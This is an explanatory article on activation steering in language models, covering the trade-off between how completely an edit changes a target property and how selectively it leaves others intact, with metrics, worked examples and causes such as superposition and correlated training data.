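# The trade-off between completeness and selectivity when steering language models

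## What are completeness and selectivity in steering?

Steering changes what a language model writes by editing the numbers it computes as it runs, without changing its weights. The goal is usually to change one property of the output, such as its politeness or whether a verb is singular or plural. Completeness is how fully the edit changes that property, and selectivity is how little it changes all the others. In practice, making an edit more complete usually makes it less selective. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) measured both and found a trade-off between them in every editing method it tested.

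### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model first cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The vector that a token has after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer, and many authors say "activation" for the same thing. A layer adds to the hidden state it receives instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, give the rule for one layer. Apart from some rescaling, it comes to this:

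new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + feed-forward output

The attention part moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward part works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

Each layer works on the running sum, so an edit in the middle of the model affects the output. Suppose a researcher changes one token's hidden state after layer 6 of 12. Layer 7 computes its additions from the changed vector, layer 8 from the result, and so on up to the output. Attention in the later layers can also carry the change to other tokens. Layers 1 to 6 are unaffected because they have already run. An edit after layer 12 acts directly on the word prediction, while an early edit passes through many more layers that can amplify it, spread it or partly undo it.

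The simplest kind of edit adds a fixed direction, the steering vector, to the hidden state:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original hidden state, v the steering vector and α the intervention strength. A common way to compute v is to take the average hidden state over examples that show the wanted behaviour and subtract the average over examples that lack it. A larger α moves the hidden state further along v, and a negative α moves it in the opposite direction.

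Researchers train probes to find out what a hidden state contains. A probe is a small classifier that takes the hidden state as input and predicts some property of the text. If a probe can predict from the hidden state alone whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, then the hidden state encodes that property in some form.

### The boy with the keys

Canby and colleagues illustrate their definitions with the sentence "The boy with the keys [MASK] the door". BERT, a model Google released in 2018, has to fill in the blank marked [MASK]. The correct verb is "opens", not "open", because the subject, "boy", is singular. "Keys" is plural and sits right next to the blank, but it doesn't affect which verb form is correct. On Canby and colleagues' test set of sentences like this, BERT preferred the correct form 98.62% of the time.

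Suppose the target property is the subject's grammatical number, and the edit changes it from singular to plural. The non-target property is the number of "keys", which should stay plural. Probes on BERT's last hidden state at the blank identified the subject's number with 99.4% accuracy and the neighbouring noun's with 88.4%, so any edit aimed at the subject's number changes a vector that also encodes the noun's number.

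An edit that swaps one value for another in this way is a counterfactual intervention. The alternative, concept removal, tries to erase the subject's number. Canby and colleagues check the result of either kind of edit with validation probes, which they train on separate data from the probes that guide the edit. The table uses invented figures to illustrate the results from such probes after four different edits.

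| Edit | Probability that the subject is plural | Probability that "keys" is plural |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No edit | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Selective but incomplete | 0.35 | 0.94 |
| Complete but unselective | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Ideal | 0.98 | 0.95 |

An intervention that changes nothing is perfectly selective, so selectivity is not a useful score on its own. Neither is completeness, because one could replace the whole vector with the hidden state from another sentence with a plural subject. That would make the subject plural but discard nearly everything else about the boy, the keys and the door. Canby and colleagues therefore combine the two into a single score, reliability, which is high only when completeness and selectivity are both high.

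In the third row, BERT may well write "open", the verb the edit was meant to produce. That word alone doesn't show that the edit damaged "keys".

### Why anyone edits a hidden state

One purpose of steering is to learn how the model works. A probe can show that a property is present in the hidden state, but later layers may never use it. Causal probing tests whether they do by editing the property, letting the model finish its computation, and checking whether the output changes. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) did this with BERT by erasing grammatical properties one at a time and measuring how often BERT still predicted the right word. The word itself was visible in the input, so accuracy started at about 94%. A probe could tell where phrases begin with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer, but erasing that information slightly raised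 BERT's accuracy, from 94.0% to 94.2%. Erasing coarse part of speech (noun, verb and so on) cut accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Across the six properties tested, how well a probe could detect a property had almost no relation to how much BERT depended on it.

That kind of inference needs a selective edit, because a fall in accuracy after an erasure might come from losing the property or from losing something else that went with it. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by removing the same number of random directions from the hidden state. For part of speech, removing 264 random directions lowered accuracy by about 4.5 points, compared with 32 for the targeted ones. For dependency labels, which mark each word's grammatical role, the edit had to remove 738 directions from a vector with only 768 dimensions. Accuracy fell to 7.1%, but removing random directions also brought it down to 12.3%.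 Elazar and colleagues still count dependency labels among the properties that matter for word prediction, but the evidence looks much weaker than it does for part of speech, since removing random directions caused most of the same drop.

If an edit is incomplete, an unchanged output may only mean that the property survived. When Elazar and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers could still recover it with accuracy only 6 to 13 points below normal. Their method erased what a linear classifier could detect, but BERT evidently also encoded the information in other forms.

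The second purpose is to control a model's behaviour rather than to draw an inference. A developer might want a chatbot to be more concise, or to refuse fewer harmless requests, but otherwise to behave as before. If selectivity is poor, users get changes nobody asked for, and a developer who checks only the intended change will miss them. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that seems less expert after being steered to be more concise. It also cites earlier findings that steering towards harmless compliance, or just towards a particular output style, can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

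### What a hidden state encodes and what the model writes

Researchers can check the effect of an edit in the hidden state, using a validation probe, or in the text, using a reader or another program. These checks measure different things, but they often agree. In Canby and colleagues' experiments, edits with higher completeness and reliability generally had a larger effect on which verb BERT predicted.

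But erasing phrase boundaries changed the hidden state without changing the predictions. The direction that best detects a property is also often a poor one for steering. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared detection and steering for truthfulness and sentiment in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They built a continuous range of directions, with a good classifier at one end and the difference between the two class averages at the other. They then measured how well each direction detected the concept and how strongly it steered the model, with steering strengths set to disturb unrelated text equally. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of averages than the best direction for detection was. This also held in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept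 they tested next.

This is to be expected because a classifier does better if it avoids directions in which examples of the same class vary a lot. Its best direction tilts away from them, so it no longer points from the average negative example to the average positive one, which is the direction in which a steering edit would ideally move.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested steering on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when the model faced conflicting demands, such as JSON versus plain text or past versus present tense. The direction that best separated the two classes scored only 0.156 on the study's measure of steering success and caused refusals and repetition. A direction averaged from several probes scored 0.530. Probe-based results are therefore evidence about the hidden state, and researchers still need to check separately whether the text changed as intended.

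### Completeness and efficacy, selectivity and side effects

Steering research mostly uses its own terms, and it evaluates the text that the model generates. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms "target efficacy" and "side effects". A second language model grades efficacy by scoring each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expresses the intended concept. Side effects are losses, relative to the unsteered model, in fluency, safety, truthfulness, and abilities such as mathematics and following instructions.

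Efficacy roughly corresponds to completeness, and having few or small side effects roughly corresponds to selectivity. A complete edit has no efficacy if the model ignores the edited property. An edit that garbles the number of "keys" is unselective, but it has no visible side effect unless the model goes on to write something that depends on how many keys there are. Steering can also have a side effect, such as making the model ramble, that doesn't correspond to any single property a researcher would have thought to train a probe for.

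The terms can also confuse readers who move between papers. Ong and colleagues call the behaviour they steer the "source" and every behaviour they measure a "target", including those that steering was supposed to leave unchanged. Elsewhere, the target is what one intends to change. The two vocabularies have also started to mix. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that steers hidden states using the model's own next-word scores, with no probe to guide the edit, and reports the method's completeness and selectivity.

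### Where the terms come from

The pairing of completeness and selectivity goes back to the amnesic probing paper, which appeared as a preprint in 2020 and in a journal in 2021. In their discussion, Elazar and colleagues wrote that they would like to neutralise a property entirely ("completeness") while keeping the rest of the representation intact ("selectivity"). They doubted that this was fully possible, since a model may not store part of speech separately from other properties of the text. They gave neither term a formula, but they did test for selectivity by giving the erased labels back to the model, retraining the part that predicts words, and checking whether accuracy recovered.

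Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, restated the goal as doing maximal damage to one property and minimal damage to the rest. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, argued that a more powerful edit may be more complete but less selective, since it may also do more collateral damage, which makes it hard to tell what caused a change in the model's behaviour. Canby and colleagues measured this trade-off the same year, and it is the first finding listed in the abstract of their paper's final version, published in December 2025.

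"Selectivity" has an older meaning in the same field, which describes how far to trust a probe and involves no edit to the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worried that a probe might score well by memorising its training data. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, trained a probe on those labels as well, and defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the random one. A simple linear probe for part of speech scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one, for a selectivity of 26.0. A more flexible probe scored 97.3% on the real task, but its selectivity was only 4.5 because it learned the random labels almost as well. Barez and colleagues still use the word in this sense in their survey.

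## How are completeness and selectivity measured?

Canby and colleagues score an edit using a validation probe, which takes a hidden state and returns a probability for each value of a property, such as 0.98 for a singular subject and 0.02 for a plural one. They treat these probabilities as the degree to which the model encodes each value. Completeness measures how close the edit brings the target property's probabilities to their goal, and selectivity measures how little the probabilities of other properties change. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

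### The formulas

The comparison uses total variation distance, which Khorasani and colleagues, who adopt the same scores, write out as half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(P, Q) = ½ × Σ |P(z) − Q(z)|

The sum runs over the values z of the property. TV is the amount of probability that has to move between values to turn P into Q. It is 0 when P and Q are identical and 1 when they put all their probability on different values.

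A counterfactual intervention aims for probability 1 on the new value:

completeness = 1 − TV(probabilities after the edit, goal)

Since the goal puts all the probability on one value, this equals the probability the probe gives to that value. If the property has more than two values, Canby and colleagues average over every value the edit could switch to.

Concept removal has a different goal. If the hidden state no longer encodes the property, the probe should find all k values equally likely. No set of probabilities over k values can be further than 1 − 1/k from that uniform goal, so the formula stretches the distance to fill the whole range from 0 to 1:

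completeness = 1 − k/(k − 1) × TV(probabilities after the edit, uniform)

For grammatical number, k is 2, so the factor is 2. If the probe still assigns "singular" a probability of 0.9 after an attempted removal, the distance from (0.5, 0.5) is 0.4 and completeness is 0.2. Without the factor, completeness would be 0.6, and a removal that did nothing could score 0.5.

Canby and colleagues use a uniform distribution as the goal for removal, even though 69.8% of the subjects in the test sentences are singular and a classifier with no information would do best to predict "singular". They argue that a classifier can learn to do this only by training on edited hidden states, and neither the validation probes nor the model are trained on them. If nothing in the hidden state favours singular over plural, the probe's prediction shouldn't either. (For the different task of hiding a protected attribute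 from future classifiers, they would use the label frequencies as the goal.) The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because validation probes are trained on data with the same imbalance and could still favour "singular" somewhat when the hidden state contains no information about grammatical number. If a probe gave "singular" a probability of 69.8% in that case, a perfect removal would have a completeness of only 0.60.

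For selectivity, the comparison is between the probe's probabilities for a non-target property before and after the edit:

selectivity = 1 − TV(after, before) / m

m = max(1 − min P, max P), where P is the set of probabilities before the edit

The normaliser m is the furthest the probabilities could have moved, which happens when all the probability ends up on the value that was least likely at the start. For example, if the probabilities start at (0.8, 0.2), m is 0.8. Dividing by m means that the largest possible disturbance always scores 0. If there are several non-target properties, selectivity is the average of their scores.

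Canby and colleagues then average completeness (C) and selectivity (S) over all the test sentences and combine the two averages with a harmonic mean:

reliability = 2 × C × S / (C + S)

### A worked example

For example, an edit should make "boy" plural in "The boy with the keys [MASK] the door". After the edit, the validation probe gives a plural subject a probability of 0.9, so completeness is 0.9. For "keys", the probabilities of plural and singular change from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.4), a distance of ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. The largest possible distance, m, is 0.8, so selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. Reliability is 2 × 0.9 × 0.75 / (0.9 + 0.75), or about 0.82.

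The same formulas give these scores for the four invented edits in the previous section's table:

| Edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Plain average | Reliability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No edit | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.04 |
| Selective but incomplete | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Complete but unselective | 0.98 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Ideal | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

An intervention that does nothing gets about half the maximum score from a plain average of completeness and selectivity, but almost zero from the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of its two inputs when that input is small. Canby and colleagues compare this to the F1 score for classifiers, which combines precision and recall in the same way so that a classifier can't score well by answering "yes" to everything.

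### Training the validation probes

Both measurements depend on probes. Canby and colleagues use 40% of their sentences to train validation probes, another 40% to train the probes that guide the edits, and the last 20% for testing. If the same probe were used to guide and evaluate an edit, the edit could score well just because it fit that probe's quirks.

The two properties must also be statistically independent in the validation data, which they aren't in ordinary text. In the test sentences that have a noun between subject and verb, that noun is plural about 14% of the time after a singular subject and about 29% of the time after a plural one. A probe for the number of "keys" could therefore become a little more accurate by using the number of "boy". An edit to "boy" would then shift the probe's output for "keys" even if the encoding of "keys" were intact, and measured selectivity would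 be too low. Similarly, the probe for "boy" could rely on the number of "keys", and an edit that changed "keys" could then be scored as more complete than it was.

To prevent this, Canby and colleagues train validation probes on the largest random subset in which the two properties are independent and each keeps its original frequencies. They train the probes that guide the edits on data that keeps the correlation, because researchers often can't remove such correlations in practice and the scores should reflect the resulting damage.

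The type of validation probe also affects the scores somewhat. Canby and colleagues tried linear probes and small neural networks, and used the most accurate, which was always a neural network. With linear validation probes, linear edits scored lower on selectivity and concept removal scored higher on completeness, but the methods' reliability ranking at each layer stayed the same.

### Swapping activations between inputs

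Another way to check an edit is to ask the model questions. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides a dataset for this, with five types of entity, such as cities and verbs, and at least four attributes for each type. The attributes of a city are its country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude.

Suppose they want to know whether some part of the hidden state, which they call a feature, holds a city's continent. They run Llama 2 7B on "Tokyo is a large city" and record the feature's value. Then they run the model on "Paris is in the continent of" and replace the feature's value for Paris with the one from Tokyo. If the answer changes from "Europe" to "Asia", the feature holds the continent. They make the same swap while the model completes "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be "French". The technique's name is interchange intervention, and it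 yields two scores:

Cause = share of questions about the target attribute that get the second entity's answer

Iso = share of questions about other attributes that keep the original answer, averaged over those attributes

Cause corresponds to completeness and Iso (for "isolation") to selectivity. The scores depend on what the model does with the feature, and the inserted value is one the model produces on real text. But the method needs questions with short, definite answers that the model already gets right, so it suits capitals and verb tenses better than politeness. Canby and colleagues describe RAVEL as broadly analogous to their own framework and add that methods for making such swaps train on pairs of inputs that differ only in the target property, which probes don't need.

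Huang and colleagues combine the scores with a plain average:

Disentangle = ½ × (Cause + Iso)

This average has the flaw that the table above illustrates. An edit that does nothing has a Cause near 0 and an Iso near 1, which gives it a Disentangle score of about 50%. On entities held out from training, replacing the entire hidden state scored 40.5%, and features from a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks a hidden state into many components, few of them active at once) scored 48.6%. Both scores are lower than making no edit would get. The best method scored 60.1%, only about 10 points higher than making no edit. Cause and Iso are more informative when reported separately.

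### Scoring generated text

If the target is a topic or a tone, it shows up across a whole reply, and researchers usually have a second language model grade the text. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, introduced the scale from 0 to 2 that several later studies use. The judge model rates how well each reply includes the intended concept, how closely it relates to the user's instruction, and how fluent it is. The overall score is again a harmonic mean:

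overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, but a single rating of 0 makes the overall score 0. An unsteered reply that never mentions the concept therefore scores 0, however good it is otherwise. For each concept, Wu and colleagues sample ten instructions, pick the intervention strength that scores best on five of them, and report the score on the other five. This keeps a lucky choice of strength from inflating the result.

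AxBench computes the harmonic mean for each reply and then averages, whereas Canby and colleagues average first. The order can change the score substantially. Suppose a method fully changes the target but destroys the non-target property on half the sentences, and does nothing on the other half. Average completeness and selectivity are both 0.5, so reliability is 0.5. Scored sentence by sentence, the method would get 0, because it never changes the target while preserving the non-target property.

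The judge's questions are also quite narrow. In the instruction prompt that Yang and colleagues reproduce from AxBench, the judge has to rate only whether the reply is on topic, disregarding coherence and informativeness. A fluent, relevant answer can therefore get full marks even if it is false. Detecting that kind of damage requires separate benchmarks, such as the ones Yang and colleagues use for truthfulness and mathematics.

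Yang and colleagues report that, to validate AxBench's judge, five people rated 30 steered replies each. The judge's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.58, and the people's ratings correlated with one another at 0.57. The judge therefore did about as well as another person would, but the people's own agreement was fairly modest. *MetaSteer* (2026) compared judges from three companies on the same type of task. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.65 for replies steered by prompting to 0.83 for replies from a fine-tuned model, and the ranking of steering methods was stable across judges.

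*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) found the same pattern with two judges. Its main method scored +15.25% with one and +15.42% with the other, but verdicts on individual close cases changed with the judge and with the wording of the judge's instructions. Judge scores seem adequate for comparing methods over many replies, but much less so for deciding whether steering harmed a particular reply.

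### Where the scores can mislead

A selectivity score covers only the properties that someone chose to check. Canby and colleagues check one, the number of the neighbouring noun, so an edit could disrupt the verb's tense without lowering the score. Results from Khorasani and colleagues illustrate how much the choice matters. They tested four editing methods on CausalGym, a collection of sentences for studying grammar, using the type of the most recent preposition, if there is one, as the non-target property. On one set of sentences about pronoun agreement, all four methods had a selectivity of exactly 1.0000 on both models tested. These sentences probably contain few prepositions, so the probe's output is almost always the same and no edit can change it. In a set built around prepositional phrases, one method's selectivity was 0.05. On Wikipedia sentences, with the neighbouring noun's number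 as the non-target property, the same four methods scored between 0.32 and 0.996.

A short list of possible side effects may be enough for a causal experiment, which only needs to check for changes that could affect the outcome. For verb agreement, the obvious one to check is a change to a nearby noun. A chatbot developer can't narrow the list like that, and the best remedy is to check many more behaviours. Ong and colleagues had a judge score every reply on 67 behaviours, using six sets of prompts so that each behaviour had a chance to appear. They also steered in random directions to measure how much the scores moved by chance, which was about 0.007 points on a four-point scale. The smallest effect their design could detect was 0.10 to 0.12 points. A second judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the first's. A list of 67 behaviours can still omit side effects that its writers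 didn't anticipate.

A longer list of non-target properties also makes it easier for an average to hide one large side effect. If nine properties have a selectivity of 1.0 and a tenth has 0.2, the average is 0.92. With a completeness of 0.9, reliability is 0.91, which looks excellent even if the tenth property is the refusal of dangerous requests. Averaging over sentences has a similar effect. A selectivity of 0.8 can mean a slight shift in every sentence or a complete reversal in one out of five. Publishing the separate scores, or at least the worst one, fixes this. Huang and colleagues do this for cities with a grid of every attribute against every other. For one method, swapping the continent feature also changed the time zone 62% of the time.

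Some of those changes are arguably correct. If an edit moves Paris to Japan, its continent should also change, to Asia. Iso counts that change as an error, so an edit with a perfect score would leave the model placing Paris in both Japan and Europe. One solution is to measure selectivity only on properties that don't follow from the target, as with "boy" and "keys". Another is to score the properties that do follow against their correct new values.

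Huang and colleagues also don't assume that perfect scores are possible. They found that all five of their supervised methods had trouble with the same pairs, such as country and language, and they take this as evidence about how the model organises its knowledge. That is a fair reply, but it means a low Iso can reflect a careless edit, a model that stores two facts together, or a change that logic requires, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

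Another doubt about probe-based scores is that a probe may rely on information the model never uses. Khorasani and colleagues make this point about probes used to guide edits, whose boundary between singular and plural may differ from the model's own, but it applies equally to probes used to score edits. Canby and colleagues answer it with their finding that more reliable edits generally had a larger effect on BERT's choice of verb. However, most of that relationship came from completeness, and some methods changed the verb most at strengths beyond their best reliability, where selectivity had already dropped. This evidence therefore supports the completeness scores better than the selectivity scores, which is almost unavoidable because the correct verb doesn't depend on "keys". Testing selectivity through the output would require asking the model about the keys, just as RAVEL includes questions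 about other attributes.

Concept removal is especially hard to grade with probes. No English sentence has a subject like "boy" with its number deleted, so removal produces a hidden state unlike any in the probe's training data. Canby and colleagues accept that this could explain removal's low completeness scores. They attribute the problem more to the idea of a "nullified" hidden state than to any particular method, but a reader can't fully tell whether a low score comes from a failed removal or from probe error on an unfamiliar state.

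Finally, a harmonic mean gives completeness and selectivity equal weight, and users may not. An edit with scores of 0.9 and 0.5 has a reliability of 0.64 whichever way round they are. A developer adjusting a chatbot's tone would probably much prefer the selective version. The F1 score has a standard weighted form that would work here as well:

weighted reliability = (1 + β²) × C × S / (β² × C + S)

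With β = 2, which gives selectivity more weight, the selective edit scores 0.78 and the complete one 0.55. The choice of weights can also affect the edit itself, since *Steering LLMs?* (2026), like AxBench, maximises the combined score. *Steerable by Design* (2026) keeps the two sides separate, using the concept rating to measure steering and the harmonic mean of the instruction and fluency ratings to measure its side effects.

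Researchers who combine several measures into a single score can at least test whether their conclusion depends on the weights. Yang and colleagues, who averaged eleven side-effect measures, drew a million random sets of weights and checked whether any competing method beat a prompting baseline on both efficacy and side effects. When all weightings were equally likely, in at least 99.8% of draws no method did. When the weights fell mostly on a few measures, that figure dropped to 88.6% for the smaller of their two models and 92.1% for the larger, so an equal-weight average is a less reliable guide for someone who cares about only one or two side effects.

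## Why does changing one property disturb others?

Side effects have several causes, and all of them can affect the same edit. The steering vector may overlap with the directions that encode other properties, or the data used to compute it may have mixed two properties. Later layers can also spread the effect of an edit that at first changes only the target property, especially if the edited hidden state is unlike anything the model normally produces. Better methods could remove some of these side effects, but some properties are so closely linked that no edit could change one alone.

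### Overlapping directions

Suppose the strength of a property is the dot product of the hidden state with a unit vector for that property. Let v be the target property's vector, and suppose it has a cosine of 0.3 with another property's vector. Adding 4v to the hidden state raises the target property's strength by 4 and the other property's by 4 × 0.3 = 1.2.

The obvious fix is to subtract the overlap and steer with v − 0.3u. This vector is orthogonal to u (at right angles to it), so it doesn't change the other property. It moves the target 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 times as far as v does. A push of 4 now moves the target by 3.64, and raising the strength to about 4.4 restores the original effect.

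Subtracting a small overlap barely weakens the push along the steering direction v, but the loss grows with the square of the cosine. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) measured directions for the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and found a cosine of 0.682 between openness and extraversion. Subtracting that overlap from either direction would leave only 0.53 of its push. Losses from several overlaps also add up. If ten other properties are orthogonal to one another and each has a cosine of 0.3 with v, subtracting all ten leaves 0.10. When the researchers made all five trait directions orthogonal, steering became much weaker, so they subtracted only overlaps above 0.5.

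### More properties than dimensions

A space with d dimensions has room for only d mutually orthogonal directions, but language models seem to encode far more properties than that. This is called superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to store five input features in two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

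If five feature directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, each has a cosine of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. A push of 4 along one feature would therefore change its two neighbours by about 1.2 and the other two by about −3.2.

Steering one property disturbs others much less in larger spaces, because the number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so a push of 4 along one shifts the activation by about 0.06 along the other. Elhage and colleagues argue that networks can tolerate overlaps this small because few features are active at once and the nonlinear steps filter out weak signals. But a strong steering push may raise some of those signals above the level that the network filters out.

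Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it is very unclear what carries over from toy networks to real ones. But there is fairly good evidence that real models store more features than they have dimensions. *Representational Capacity* (2026) points to the millions of interpretable features that researchers extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet, orders of magnitude more than the model has dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows mathematically that a model can store exponentially many features as directions and still read them out with linear operations.

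This rules out perfect selectivity in steering. If the directions of the non-target properties span the whole space, the only vector orthogonal to all of them is the zero vector, which does nothing. One can still make a steering vector orthogonal to a chosen list of properties and accept small effects on the rest. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) makes such a compromise by choosing the least damaging edit within a set angle of the steering vector. Superposition therefore explains many small side effects quite well, but it doesn't explain why the directions for openness and extraversion have a cosine of 0.68 when thousands of dimensions are available.

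### Which notion of orthogonality matters?

The cosines above assume ordinary Euclidean geometry, but *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) showed that a model's behaviour gives no particular reason to use it. At the last layer, the model has a hidden state λ for the text so far and a vector γ(y) for each word y in its vocabulary. The probability that y comes next is proportional to exp(λ · γ(y)). Multiplying every word vector by an invertible matrix, and every hidden state by the inverse of that matrix's transpose, leaves the predictions unchanged.

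The angles between directions do change, however. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, but after doubling the first coordinate they become (2, 1) and (2, −1), with a cosine of 0.6. Two models could therefore behave identically even though the directions for gender and language are orthogonal in only one of them. According to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026), the popular hypothesis that models encode concepts as directions is a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations count as the same.

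Park and colleagues instead start from what concepts mean, calling two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. English→French and male→female are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English→French and English→Russian are not, because a word can't become French and Russian at once. Their causal inner product replaces the ordinary dot product and makes separable concepts orthogonal.

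To estimate one, they assume that learning whether a random vocabulary word is French reveals little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads to a family of possible formulas, from which they choose the simplest:

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b

Here a and b are concept directions among the word vectors, such as the average difference between the words in pairs like "queen" and "king" or "woman" and "man". Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors across the vocabulary. Multiplying a concept direction by Cov(γ)⁻¹ gives the matching steering vector for the hidden state.

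Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B and found that the directions for most pairs were nearly orthogonal. The exceptions were mostly related concepts, such as different verb forms. Steering from male to female at a strength of 0.2 made "queen" the most likely next word after "Long live the". In similar contexts, the same steering did not change the ratio between the probabilities of "King" and "king", so it changed gender without affecting capitalisation.

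*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the near-orthogonality is weak evidence. The covariance step makes almost any set of directions look orthogonal, including joy and sadness, categories filled with random objects, and concepts built from untrained random word vectors. This seriously weakens claims about what the geometry means, but it weakens the steering result less, because a small overlap still produces a small side effect even if almost any two directions would have one. The larger limitation for steering is that Park and colleagues studied only the last layer, whereas most steering is applied to the middle layers.

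Their mathematics still suggests comparing the steering vector with the direction that the model uses to *read* the other concept. The dot product of the two determines the side effect at the last layer, and it stays the same under every change of coordinates that preserves the predictions. The cosine between two steering vectors, which researchers report far more often, can change under those same changes of coordinates.

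### Correlated training data

A steering vector can also overlap with another property because the two properties were correlated in the data used to build it, even if the model encodes them separately. Suppose 80% of the polite examples in a contrast set are long, compared with 20% of the impolite ones. The difference between the two averages then contains 60% of the difference between long and short texts, so adding it makes replies longer as well as more polite.

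A trained probe may still use length even when politeness alone is enough to classify every example. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved this for linear classifiers that maximise the margin, which is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example. They make the conditions as favourable as they can by assuming that the concept has its own dimensions in the hidden state and that those dimensions classify every training example correctly.

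In a small invented example, the first coordinate encodes gender and the second encodes profession. The women who are hardest to classify are at (1, 1) and the hardest men are at (−1, −1), while easier cases are at (3, −1) and (−3, 1). A probe that uses only the gender coordinate classifies everyone correctly, with a margin of 1. A probe that weights gender and profession equally also does, with a margin of 1.41, so training produces the second probe. Its direction has a cosine of 0.71 with profession, and an edit along it moves profession as far as gender.

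The other property only has to correlate with the label among the examples closest to the boundary, not across the whole dataset.

Kumar and colleagues then tested how this affects iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the erasure method that Elazar and colleagues used on BERT. INLP trains a probe, deletes the probe's direction from the hidden state, and repeats. They started with classifiers that did not use the concept, so erasing it should have changed nothing. One classifier detected whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept to erase was the presence of negation words such as "never". Enough rounds of erasure reduced this classifier's accuracy to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data given to INLP, but not when they were uncorrelated. On two Twitter datasets, where the concepts were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60%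 at every level of correlation above zero.

Stopping early did not solve the problem. In one synthetic dataset, the classifier's task was to detect number words, the concept to erase was sentence length, and the two labels agreed 80% of the time. By the round in which accuracy first dropped, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's output probability by about 25%. The classifier had ignored length until the attempt to erase it made the classifier sensitive to it. Kumar and colleagues conclude that amnesic probing can falsely indicate that a model uses a property.

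Canby and colleagues object that critiques of this kind have tested only linear concept removal, and they found counterfactual edits much more reliable. Their objection limits how far the experiments generalise, but the proof is about the probe, so a counterfactual edit that follows the same linear probe has the same tilt towards profession.

This cause looks the easiest to remove. Kumar and colleagues suggest using pairs of texts that differ only in the concept, and Park and colleagues' word pairs work the same way. If French text were mostly about men, a probe for French could also pick up gender, but a direction built from translated word pairs would not. Such pairs are easy to collect for gender or tense. For a concept like expertise, it is hard to write two replies that differ in nothing else, and the pairs must also be varied enough to cover every form the concept takes.

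### Later layers

An edit that is orthogonal to another property's direction in the layer where it is made can still disturb that property in later layers. Suppose a neuron in a later layer computes max(0, p + h − 1), where p is politeness and h is how harmful a request appears, and adds the result to the direction for refusal. Steering raises p from 0 to 1 and changes nothing else. The neuron's output stays at 0 for a harmless request with h = 0, but it rises from 0 to 0.8 for a borderline request with h = 0.8, which makes the model more likely to refuse.

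If the layer were linear, a researcher could calculate the effect once and subtract it from the steering vector. But in this example, the right correction is 0 for one request and 0.8 for the other, so no fixed vector suits both. An edit that adapts to each input could do better.

Rescaling is another nonlinear step. Most models bring the hidden state to a standard length before each layer uses it. If the state has length 10 and steering adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to it, the new length is 14.1. Rescaling then reduces everything the state already encoded to 71% of its former strength.

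The conversion into word probabilities is nonlinear too. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) give the example "He is my". Steering from male to female should move probability from "father" to "mother" and leave "friend" unchanged, but adding a probe's direction to the last hidden state can make "friend" more likely. They found this leakage in Gemma-3-4B with a prompt ending in "to build and". Steering towards third-person verbs should have moved probability from "maintain" to "maintains", but along the way a significant share went to the unrelated word "to". The ratio between two words' probabilities can stay constant while both lose probability to a third word, so the earlier finding about "King" and "king" didn't rule out such leaks.

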